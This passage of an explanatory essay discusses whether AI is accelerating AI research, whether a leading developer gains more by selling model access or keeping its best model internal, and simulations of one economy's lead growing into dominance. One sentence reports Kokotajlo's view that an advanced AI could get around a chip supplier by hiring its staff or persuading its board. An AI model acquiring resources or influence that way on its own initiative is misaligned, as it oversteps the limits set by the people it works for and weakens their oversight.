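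AI may also be helping more than this suggests. Research gets harder as people find the easy improvements, so steady progress could mean that AI is offsetting a slowdown. Developers have also hired more staff and bought more chips, which makes the effect of AI hard to isolate. The index covers released models, so a speed-up inside a laboratory would appear in it only after some delay. The data to June 2026 are therefore evidence against a large net acceleration by that date, but one could already have begun.

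### Sell it or keep it?

Hall argued that a self-improving AI would do best to specialise and buy whatever else it needs from others. For an AI developer, this usually means selling access to its models and spending the revenue on chips.

Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, and customers will pay $9 for what the leader's model produces in that hour. The leader can then use the revenue from each hour of serving customers to rent three hours of chip time for research. A project that keeps its model to itself gets only one hour for the same $3. At these prices, selling is much better, which supports both Hall and Christiano.

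The advantage disappears if the leader can't turn the money into chips. If rental prices rise to $9, an hour of serving customers pays for only one hour of research. If all the chips are under contract for the next six months, the leader can't buy more in time, and every chip serving customers is unavailable for research. A chip shortage therefore encourages a leader to keep its best model for itself, particularly if it expects rapid progress in software.

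A leader can also sell the use of an improvement without revealing how it works. Google has sold the benefits of its search methods for decades without publishing the most valuable ones. AI models are harder to protect because rivals can train on their answers. A developer could respond by selling an older model while using a better one internally. It would still get most of the revenue and give rivals less to learn from.

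Refusing to trade is riskier when the leader needs something that only one company can supply. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. If a leading AI developer wanted better machines, ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait a few months and work with the developer in second place. The leader could buy parts from ASML's suppliers and build a substitute. That would probably take many months, because much of ASML's knowledge is in its engineers' heads and on computers that are not connected to the internet. Kokotajlo thinks a sufficiently advanced AI would find a way around this, for example by hiring ASML's staff or persuading its board. If he is wrong, suppliers like ASML could claim a good part of the gains from faster AI progress.

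A government, unlike a company, could tax the whole economy, including the AI companies that trade, and give the money to a project that shares nothing. The project would then grow with the economy without selling anything. Christiano's objection is much weaker here, which is presumably why he took the possibility more seriously for large countries.

### Growing a lead through sales

Selling can also extend a lead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two competing economies with AI that can do any human job. It tracks the gaps between them in technology, its adoption, and hardware across thousands of simulations with very different assumptions.

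In some simulations, copying and slow investment wear down the early lead until the economies converge. In the others, even a modest early lead grows into extreme dominance. This can happen without self-improving AI, because widespread use produces data that improve the technology and profits that pay for more hardware, which allows still wider use.

That complicates Hall's argument, because trade can benefit both sides and still benefit the leader more. A follower that buys the leader's AI services becomes richer than it would be without them, but its payments also help finance the leader's next data centre. Trade narrows the gap only if the follower learns enough from what it buys, or invests enough of its own gains, to offset the leader's advantage from the trade.

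Sytsma finds that a follower gets much more from acting while the gap is small than from trying to stop the leader later. The follower can delay or prevent a lead that grows through sales and investment, but can usually do little about one driven by self-improving AI once it is under way. The model assumes that the AI works reliably and stays under control, and Sytsma presents the results as patterns, not forecasts. He recommends watching how fast each side puts AI to use, how heavily it invests in hardware, and how much its models improve through use.
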